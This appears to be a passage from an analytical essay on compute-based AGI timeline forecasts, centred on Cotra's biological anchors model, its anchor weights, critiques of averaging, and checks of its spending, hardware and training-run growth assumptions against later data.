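# Goodhart's Law and Anchoring in Compute-Based Forecasts of AGI

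## How a compute-based model turns two estimates into a date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means software that matches human ability at every task people can perform. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast the computation available to AI developers grows. The forecast date is the year in which the available computation reaches the required amount.

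The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Cotra estimated the required computation from quantities in biology, such as the processing power of the human brain. Her median date was about 2052, which now looks late. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He also thought that most of Cotra's premises had held up, which leaves open why the model came out some twenty years late.

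In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra traced the approach to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected AGI once a machine of that power cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated the large cost of searching for the program that such a machine would need to run a mind.

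### The units

AI developers do that search by training. They start with a neural network in a random state, feed it examples, and after each one adjust its internal settings to make right answers more likely. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of using a million labelled photographs to teach a network to tell dogs from cats. All of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the most advanced of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

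Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is three OOM more than 10^23. The base-10 logarithm (log10) of a power of ten is its exponent, so log10 of 10^23 is 23.

The training requirement is the computation it would take to train the system being forecast with the algorithms of a stated year. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Alexander illustrated the difference in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's central guess was that a human-level model would perform about 10^16 FLOP per second, and a supercomputer in Japan could already perform ten times that. But the same supercomputer would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^30 FLOP, Alexander's lowest estimate for training a brain-sized neural network.

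The definition has to include a year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that fall is 0.1 OOM per year, a system that would take 10^33 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms would take 10^32 FLOP with 2030 algorithms.

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms on one scale by multiplying the physical computation of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for a training run in 2030, with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

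### The equation

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the date follows from a subtraction and what Alexander calls "simple division":

years to AGI = (log10 of training requirement − log10 of present effective compute) ÷ growth rate in OOM per year

Suppose that AGI requires 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that effective compute in 2020 was the 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3, and that it grows by 0.4 OOM per year, a factor of about 2.5. The gap is 33 − 23 = 10 OOM, which takes 10 / 0.4 = 25 years to close, so AGI arrives in 2045.

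Because the date depends on the logarithm of the required compute, a large error in that estimate can have a small effect on the date. If the true requirement is 10^34, ten times the guess, the date is only 2.5 years later. An error in the growth rate can matter more. At 0.8 OOM per year instead of 0.4, the wait drops from 25 years to 12.5.

That growth rate is itself a sum. Developers get more physical computation when they spend more money and when each dollar buys more FLOP, and they get more out of each FLOP when algorithms improve. The yearly multiples multiply together, so their logarithms add:

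growth rate = growth in spending + growth in FLOP per dollar + algorithmic progress (all in OOM per year)

A forecaster can also leave algorithmic progress out of the growth rate and lower the requirement by the same amount each year. The gap closes at the same speed, so the date does not change. Cotra used this second method.

### What Cotra added

Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI) rather than AGI. TAI is AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. In her interview with Filan, she described this as growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. For the calculation, she imagined one trained model with enough copies working around the world to have that effect. The model could qualify even if it were somewhat less capable than a human overall.

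In place of a single requirement she used a probability distribution. For the hypotheses to which she gave the most weight, she built it from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a human does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds for which the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. K·P^α is the number of stretches of length H that training takes, and it grows with P, the number of parameters (the network's adjustable settings). Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from the behaviour of existing networks. Multiplying the three terms gives the total computation needed for training.

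Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She found anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and the median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon. She then combined these estimates with others based on biological quantities, including the computation of one human childhood and of all of evolution. She told Filan that the combined distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

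Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a requirement of 10^33 FLOP would have cost 10^16 dollars, or ten quadrillion. According to Alexander, she projected that cheaper hardware would halve the price of computation about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also projected that the amount the largest project was willing to spend would climb quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. Together, these rates narrow the gap between the requirement and the compute that project could buy by roughly 0.4 OOM per year from 2025 on.

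Each future year then has a largest affordable training run, and the probability that TAI is affordable by that year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below that size. For example, if a project in some year can pay for the equivalent of 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a fifth of the distribution lies below 10^30, the model gives a 20% chance that TAI is affordable by then. The largest affordable run grows each year, and the probability rises fastest when the run's size is in the range of requirements that Cotra considered most likely.

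The model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly different figures of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The remaining probability in 2100, roughly 20%, covers compute requirements that nobody could afford to meet this century, including some probability that Cotra reserved in case all of her biological estimates were far too low.

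Cotra revised these dates fairly soon. In August 2022 she gave a median of about 2040, with a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She offered these as rough personal estimates and expected them to be volatile. The most important change was a lower bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the rest would follow quickly. Automating one field should also take a smaller model and shorter effective horizons than automating all of them. In addition, she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. At 0.4 OOM per year, correcting that error moves the date about two and a half years earlier. In 2026 Alexander supposed that her estimates had shortened again.

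### What the forecast does not claim

Cotra's report opens with a notice that it is a work in progress and does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She released it in September 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, which explained that she had worked mostly on the structure of the framework. She wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux", that she had not pinned down many of the inputs, and that there might well be errors. She asked readers not to share the key graphs by themselves. When Filan asked whether people should have been very uncertain about AGI before her report, she agreed and said they should still be very uncertain after it.

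Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) described the model's output as the probability that the required compute is attainable in a given year, which is narrower than the probability that TAI exists. Cotra used the year developers could afford the compute as a proxy for the year TAI would arrive. She told Filan that TAI could come sooner if several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, had the same effect before any single model did, or later if developers had the compute but lacked the data or the training environments. Karnofsky described the central assumption as the idea that computing power is the bottleneck, and that whoever can pay for it will probably get TAI. He said Cotra expected her model to give dates that were too early over the next few years and too late more than fifty years out, and to be most useful in between.

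Cotra accepted computation as a stand-in because it looked better to her than plotting what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today, and extending the line. Computation at least has units, whereas forecasters who try to plot AI's abilities cannot agree on what the vertical axis should measure. Cotra had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go, and others that it had solved vision, hearing and language and needed only a couple more years to put them together. Karnofsky, in a second post, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still valued it, in the words of his title, for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

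One reader argued in a comment under the release post that the framework assumes almost nothing, since someone who believes data is the bottleneck can greatly raise the requirement and add a growth trend for data collection. This seems right and helps explain why the framework has lasted. The research group Epoch AI built its Direct Approach model from the same parts: a compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost of computation. In its original model, the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, based the effective compute requirement for an automated programmer on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. But the framework accepts any requirement and any growth rate, so it gives no protection against bad ones, and nearly all of the information in the date comes from the inputs.

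### Where the date can go wrong

The date can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. People easily confuse the possible reasons, partly because "anchor" and "anchoring bias" sound alike.

An anchor is a reference quantity from which the forecaster estimates the training requirement, such as the computation a human brain performs over a childhood. The anchor may be poorly grounded. For example, the brain's computation may be a bad guide to the computation needed to train a neural network. This weakness is in the evidence, so it would affect the forecast even if the forecaster reasoned perfectly from the anchor.

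Anchoring bias is a forecaster's tendency to adjust too little from a starting number, whatever that number is. It can distort the growth rate as easily as the requirement. In the passage on algorithmic progress that Alexander quotes, Cotra wrote that she had tried to take published halving times "as anchoring points and shade them upward". Starting from a published figure is fine, but the estimate is biased if the forecaster stays too close to it, and a reader who sees only the final input cannot tell whether that happened.

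Training computation can also stop tracking capability. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its link to a goal when people optimise the measure, or when it moves outside the range where the link was observed. Training computation and capability had risen together up to 2020, and a forecast for the 2050s extends that link over many more orders of magnitude. Alexander notes a change around 2024, when developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer while they answer. Cotra's model had no term for that. Alexander doubts that the omission made her date much less accurate, but the change shows that capability can come to depend on something other than training computation.

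## Choosing the anchor: estimates of the compute AGI would need

The roboticist Hans Moravec published one of the early brain-based estimates in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Programmers had already written software for part of its job, picking out edges and movement in an image. Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain to get about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030.

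Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate early, in the first years of the 2000s, but nothing like human-level AI followed. He had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra needed to estimate the computation needed to train one. There is no single biological figure for this because, as Epoch AI pointed out in a summary of her report, it is unclear how long the human brain has been "training" (for one childhood, or since the first neurons) and how much computation took place at each moment. Cotra's six anchors are different ways of settling those two points.

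### From brain speed to training compute

Three of the anchors differ only in the effective horizon. Cotra called them the neural network anchors and gave them 65% of the total weight.

Their starting point is the brain's speed, which Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, had estimated at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Moravec's figure lies at the bottom of that range. Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay summarizes the reasoning. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that an artificial network would use computation somewhat less efficiently than a brain, so she multiplied the estimate by ten. That makes F, the computation per subjective second, 10^16 FLOP.

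Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Most networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input. She thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read (about four words a second) and how fast they react (in about a quarter of a second). Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central estimate was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3 had about 10^11 parameters.

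The parameter count, P, determines how much experience the model needs. In the term K·P^α, Cotra set K to around 1,700 and α to around 0.8. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this gives about 6.5 × 10^14 stretches of experience, or roughly two per parameter.

The remaining quantity is the effective horizon H, the length of each stretch. Cotra divided its plausible range into three bands. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from 1,000 to 10^6 seconds (about 12 days), with a median of just under nine hours. Long horizons run from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds (32 years), with a median of about one year.

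With the medium band's median, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's own median for that band is 3 × 10^34. She used a probability distribution for each input instead of multiplying central values, and across the three bands the simple product is between 2 and 20 times higher than her medians. Epoch AI's summary also gives the short-horizon median as 10^32 FLOP, while the report gives 10^31. These differences are small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between the medians of her lowest and highest anchors, but they are a reason not to treat the medians as precise.

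### How long a horizon?

A horizon of a year is much longer than the single word that language models learn from at a time. Cotra's argument for it starts from her view that a transformative model would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to take over unfamiliar jobs or do original research. Existing training methods are far less efficient than that. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading.

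Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design a learning method as efficient as a human's. She expected that they would have to find one through training instead, by selecting for models that learn well. Evolution selected animals in a similar way, over generations that lasted months or years. By analogy, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can reward behaviour long before its benefits arrive, as when parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills carry over to longer problems by themselves. For example, a network that has really learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers of any length. Long-range behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program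 for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players in games that typically last twenty minutes, winning mostly through fast tactics.

Cotra did not know how these considerations would balance out. In one of her toy models, some fraction of the training data goes to skills that play out over one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. The compute requirement rises in proportion to the horizon, so changing this fraction, which nobody has measured, can change the requirement by a factor of more than 100,000.

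### Genome, childhood and evolution

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the speed of 10^16 FLOP per second but replaced the parameter count with the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that can build large brains, rather than among all possible brains directly. She assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since a genome's fitness became clear only after about a generation. The median estimate was 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

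That is close to the 3 × 10^34 of the medium-horizon anchor, a similarity Alexander found weird. It is mostly a coincidence. The genome anchor has about 400,000 times fewer parameters, which cuts the number of stretches of experience by a factor of about 30,000, but each stretch is about 5,000 times longer, which offsets most of that cut. The two anchors also share the same estimate of F, so the genome anchor is not an independent check on the neural network anchor.

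Cotra herself was sceptical of the genome anchor because a network with so few parameters would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, and nobody knew how to build one. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost of learning to learn, someone could have trained a model that picks up a new video game as quickly as a person for $2 million to $3 million. Several groups had tried to build such models and failed. She estimated that it would cost $200 million with an ordinary network, which would explain the failures. Alexander's more basic objection was that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that much of the human genome deals with things like the shape of the kidney.

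The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low an estimate of the compute needed for training, because GPT-3's training data already contained about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and because babies are born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She raised the median by three orders of magnitude, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

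She then cut off the low end of all the distributions. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much compute were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already, so she set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

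For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. The worms account for most of the total because there have been so many of them for so long. By Cotra's figures, the brains of all humans now alive perform nearly as much computation per second as all the nematodes, but there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of that time.

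### The medians and the weights

| Anchor | Reference quantity | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain speed; horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed; one parameter per byte of genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed; horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
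| Long horizon | Brain speed; horizon of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| All anchors too low | None | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

These are the weights in Cotra's report. Alexander's 2022 essay lists the same weights, but Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long horizon.

Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that needs the most compute. She put the chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough at 90%, and thought that 75% would also be defensible but 50% would not. For the long-horizon anchor's compute or less she said 80%, which left 10% for evolution, though she could see how someone might say one third. She gave the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors 35% between them. The medium-horizon anchor got 30% because she thought methods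 for shortening horizons would probably bring months down to hours or days, but were less likely to bring them down to seconds. The long-horizon anchor got the remaining 15%.

None of these percentages comes from data. Cotra wrote that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. Among the people she had talked to, different intuitions about the horizon were an important source of disagreement over dates.

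### The comparison between nature and engineering

Some critics reject biological estimates altogether. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called them a trick that never works, though Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. Someone who accepts the general approach must still accept a premise about engineering. To estimate a machine's compute from a brain's, Cotra needed to know how much worse or better human designs are than natural ones, and she assumed that other technologies are a guide.

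Alexander noted arguments on both sides. Human designers should do better than the blind chance of evolution, but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Cotra, had compared artefacts with their natural counterparts. According to Cotra, he found that artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

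So the factor differs across domains, by a hundredfold within each measure and by more than that between measures. Cotra had to decide which measure a brain's computation most resembles. She compared the brain's speed to the energy an artefact uses in operation, and the computation of a lifetime to the energy needed to make the artefact. The analogy is reasonable, but nothing in the comparison of artefacts supports it. She settled on adjustments of a factor of 10 for speed and 1,000 for a lifetime, both at the bottom of Christiano's ranges.

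The choice has a large effect on the neural network anchors because F enters the formula twice. A model with a higher F also has more parameters and therefore needs more data, so each extra order of magnitude in F adds nearly two orders of magnitude to the training requirement. If Cotra had used the middle of Christiano's range for energy use, a factor of 100, the neural network medians would have been nearly a hundred times higher.

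As another check, she compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains have about the same computing power. Alexander reports that in one of these comparisons, AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. He said he had no idea what this meant, and asked, "Impressive at what?" It is hard to see how anyone could compare their impressiveness to within a factor of ten. The check might have exposed a gross error, for instance if networks with the computing power of a bee had been doing the work of engineers, but it cannot distinguish a factor of 10 from a factor of 100.

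### Does the computation of nematodes matter?

The evolution anchor has drawn a good deal of criticism even though its weight is only 10%, partly because some readers treat it as an upper bound. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections and the size of the correction each would imply. They separated the computation that evolution performed from the computation people would need to rerun it, two quantities that critics often confuse.

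Several critics think that 10^41 FLOP is too low because Cotra counted only brains. Animals evolved in a world of weather, terrain and other animals, and rerunning evolution would mean simulating some of that too. Nuño Sempere's rough figures for the environment were between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which would not noticeably change a total of 10^41. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take about 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt planned to narrow this range but gave up after about twenty hours because they could not find out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence.

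A forum reader tried to show that simulating the environment would not take too much compute. If it received 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than half of what the nematodes' brains use, every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would have the power of a good graphics card. That sounds like enough for a detailed landscape, but if each worm needed its own detailed surroundings, the same compute would provide only a few thousand FLOP per second per worm. Whether this is enough compute therefore depends on whether the simulation has to include the worms.

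Ege Erdil raised a different objection, based on a selection effect. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to estimate the compute it took, so intelligence may have evolved unusually quickly on Earth. He thought this could add as much as six orders of magnitude to the estimate.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to use energy to set an upper bound on the figure. Erdil had calculated that all the sunlight that reached the Earth could power 10^45 FLOP at the best efficiency physics allows. Living things are much less efficient. Using the human brain's efficiency, Ahuja and Schmidt got 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using the whole body's, 2 × 10^40. If these bounds hold, Cotra's estimate is too high by a factor of two to five, which is very little on this scale. Her arithmetic seems sound, at least for the quantity she set out to estimate.

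The best evidence suggests that training AGI would take less computation than animal brains performed over the course of evolution. By Cotra's calculation, training AlphaStar took less computation than animal brains collectively perform in one second. If evolution were the right yardstick, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra also pointed out that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals the habitat can feed, not necessarily on how many are useful for evolving intelligence. A researcher trying to evolve intelligence would probably not keep 10^21 worms. Cotra still left her estimate unadjusted, partly as "an easy fudge" for things she might have undercounted.

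The nematodes are therefore a poor guide to how much compute training needs, and 10^41 FLOP makes sense only as a loose ceiling. That ceiling has little influence on the median date, because nearly all of the evolution distribution already lies above the median of the combined distribution, and moving it higher leaves that median where it was. Moving the evolution distribution higher does lower the chance of TAI late in this century, so another six orders of magnitude would matter to someone who uses the anchor to argue that TAI is likely by 2100.

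### What it means to average rival hypotheses

Cotra combined the anchors by adding up their probability distributions, each multiplied by its weight:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w₆p₆(x)

Here x is the training requirement, p₁ to p₆ are the six distributions and w₁ to w₆ are their weights. The remaining 10% of the probability covers requirements above all the anchors. This is a mixture distribution, which is appropriate when exactly one of the hypotheses is true and nobody knows which.

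David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, thought this threw away information. He argued that the frameworks contradict one another even though they are all supposed to measure the same thing. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result, which gives a value weight only if every distribution does.

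The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose one estimate is centred on 10^31 FLOP and another on 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and both get equal weight. The mixture has two peaks, with a mean of 34.5 on the log scale and a standard deviation of about 4. It represents the view of someone who expects either a low number or a high one. The product has a single peak at 34.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it is most confident about a value that is unlikely under both estimates. Roodman noticed this oddity but defended the result as the least unlikely value given everything known.

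A reader of the review replied that the anchors are not measurements of this kind, because the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses describe different ways the first TAI might come about. They cannot both be true, so there is no reason to look for a value on which they agree.

The reply seems right. If feedback after thirty seconds is enough to train TAI, the requirement is near 10^31 FLOP, and if the feedback has to come after a year, the requirement is near 10^38. Neither case suggests 3 × 10^34. Multiplication is also valid only if the estimates are independent, but five of the six anchors start from the same figure for the speed of the brain. An error in that figure would shift all five in the same direction, and multiplication would still count each one as new evidence.

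Roodman did not want anyone to apply the multiplication mechanically, however. He made a more useful suggestion, which was to ask what would have to be true for the frameworks to agree and to build one model from the answer. His model has two levels of training. At the lower level, a single network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the upper level, evolution or, in the case of AI, researchers search for a better design. In this model, the lifetime and evolution anchors are the two levels of one process, and the compute needed for TAI depends on how much of the upper level researchers can skip. Forecasters can investigate how much that is, whereas a weight of 5% or 10% only records how plausible an anchor seems.

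### Do the extremes cancel?

Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post contains a defence of the averaging. He thought the strange anchors did no harm because the highest and the lowest cancel out. What remains is the most plausible one, a human-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and if the model keeps only that anchor its estimates "barely change". (He gets some details wrong: he counts five anchors, and gives 10^45 FLOP for evolution.)

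Cotra's numbers support him on the median. The weighted average of the six medians, taken on the log scale, is about 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, while the median for the medium-horizon anchor alone is 3 × 10^34. Growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year would cover that difference in about two months.

The agreement comes from the weights, though. The anchors below the medium horizon have weights of 5%, 20% and 10%, for a total of 35%. Those above it have 15% and 10%, and the 10% reserved for "all too low" brings that side to 35% as well. Because the two sides have equal weight, the median of the mixture has to fall near the medium-horizon anchor, wherever the outer anchors are. The median would hardly move even if the lifetime anchor were at 10^25 FLOP and the evolution anchor at 10^60.

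In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander tried other weights: 20% each for the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, and nothing for the genome anchor. He also changed several of the inputs for growth and spending, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But his new weights were balanced too, with 40% below the medium horizon and 40% above it, so the test doesn't show how far unbalanced weights would move the median.

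Putting all the weight on the short horizon lowers the requirement by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which at 0.4 OOM per year makes TAI affordable nearly nine years sooner, while putting it all on the long horizon delays the date by about nine years. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the roughly twelve-order gap to AGI, which weakens Alexander's further argument that differences between the horizons matter little compared with that gap.

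The outer anchors also cancel out only at the median. They produce much of the spread in Cotra's forecast, including a good part of the 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and of the roughly 20% chance that nobody can afford it this century. Estimating the chance of early TAI therefore still requires the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, even though the long-horizon and evolution anchors balance them at the median.

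A reply to Alexander on LessWrong objected to the reasoning itself, comparing it to that of an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the economy vanishes because Christ returns and a 10% chance that aliens make everyone extremely rich. The two extremes cancel out, but no minister would be reassured, and he would wonder how the economist had arrived at the other 80%. The writer thought that a method that counts the computation of nematodes is similarly detached from its subject, and that readers should therefore also be suspicious of its sensible-looking anchors.

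The author admitted that the comparison was hyperbolic, and it is partly unfair to Cotra. She gave the lifetime and evolution anchors a combined weight of 15% and explained at length why she doubted both. They also mark the edges of the plausible range, which the economist's aliens do not. The main point still holds, because errors that cancel are not evidence that a method is good, and here they cancel because the weights happen to balance them. The medium-horizon anchor therefore needs other support.

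Alexander offered one such reason. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. When he wrote, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were making progress on tasks that take several hours, and could almost do tasks that take a day. He concluded that this ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He also thought AGI would not need a horizon of years, because most human projects take less time than that or can be split into shorter parts.

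But METR tests finished models, while Cotra's effective horizon is about feedback during training. A model that learned from feedback on short stretches of text might still complete tasks that take hours if its skills carry over, and Cotra had listed this among the reasons to expect a short horizon. So METR's measurements do not rule out the short-horizon anchor. If anything, success on long tasks after training on short ones would support it. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. Alexander noted that if this is right, and if the two kinds of horizon are comparable, then Cotra's short, medium and long horizons were all off by at least a factor of ten.

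## The assumed growth of effective compute

To turn a training requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP into a date, a forecaster must also assume how fast effective compute will grow. Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and much less on growth. We can now check her growth assumptions against six years of data. The data also show that longer training runs were a fourth source of growth, in addition to spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress.

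### Spending, hardware and longer runs

Cotra's projection of a $1 billion training run in 2025 required spending to double every six months, or grow 4x a year. Doubling every two years after that (1.4x a year) would bring it to $100 billion in 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the passages that explain these numbers. Cotra based the 2040 figure on what a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. That made a project of hundreds of billions of dollars possible, with 10% to 50% of the money going to the final training run. Later, spending would grow only as fast as the largest economy, at about 3% a year, and would never exceed 1% of that country's GDP, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and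 Apollo projects.

Her growth rate up to 2025 was roughly right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. But there is no sign yet of the drop to 1.4x that she expected after 2025. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show the cost of any single training run.

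Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.3x as many FLOP each year. She considered her hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 1.49x a year since 2023, but that trend is short and uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

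Cotra made a bigger mistake about the starting level of computation per dollar, which she underestimated nearly tenfold and corrected in 2022. Hadshar's collection gives three causes. Cotra had used the price of a 2018 chip, whose successor did two to three times as much computation per dollar. She had used public rental prices, while large companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that developers would get a third of a chip's theoretical speed in practice, but they soon got about half.

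This error happened to offset another. On Cotra's original figures, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The largest training run whose size is publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. At Cotra's corrected price, a run of that size would cost only about $130 million. So her forecast of physical compute in 2025 was very close, but it overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* used a statistical projection and was less accurate. Its range for 2025 ended at 10^26.14 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total.

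Several people who doubted Cotra's growth inputs expected slower growth than she did. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who later worked at Epoch AI, pointed out in 2022 how little time she had spent on these inputs. He was right about that, but a poorly researched input can be too low as well as too high. He forecast slower hardware improvement than she did, and hardware has since improved faster than she assumed. The forecasters in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes made similar mistakes. Their median forecasts were that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023.

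Cotra's model has no separate term for the length of a training run. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. If spending means the cost of a run, it already reflects length, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this definition, since costs growing 3.5x a year and hardware improving 1.49x a year multiply to 5.2x, close to the measured 5x growth in training compute. If spending means money for chips and data centres, length must be counted separately. Cotra forecast the cost of the run, so leaving out its length did little harm.

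### The error on algorithmic progress

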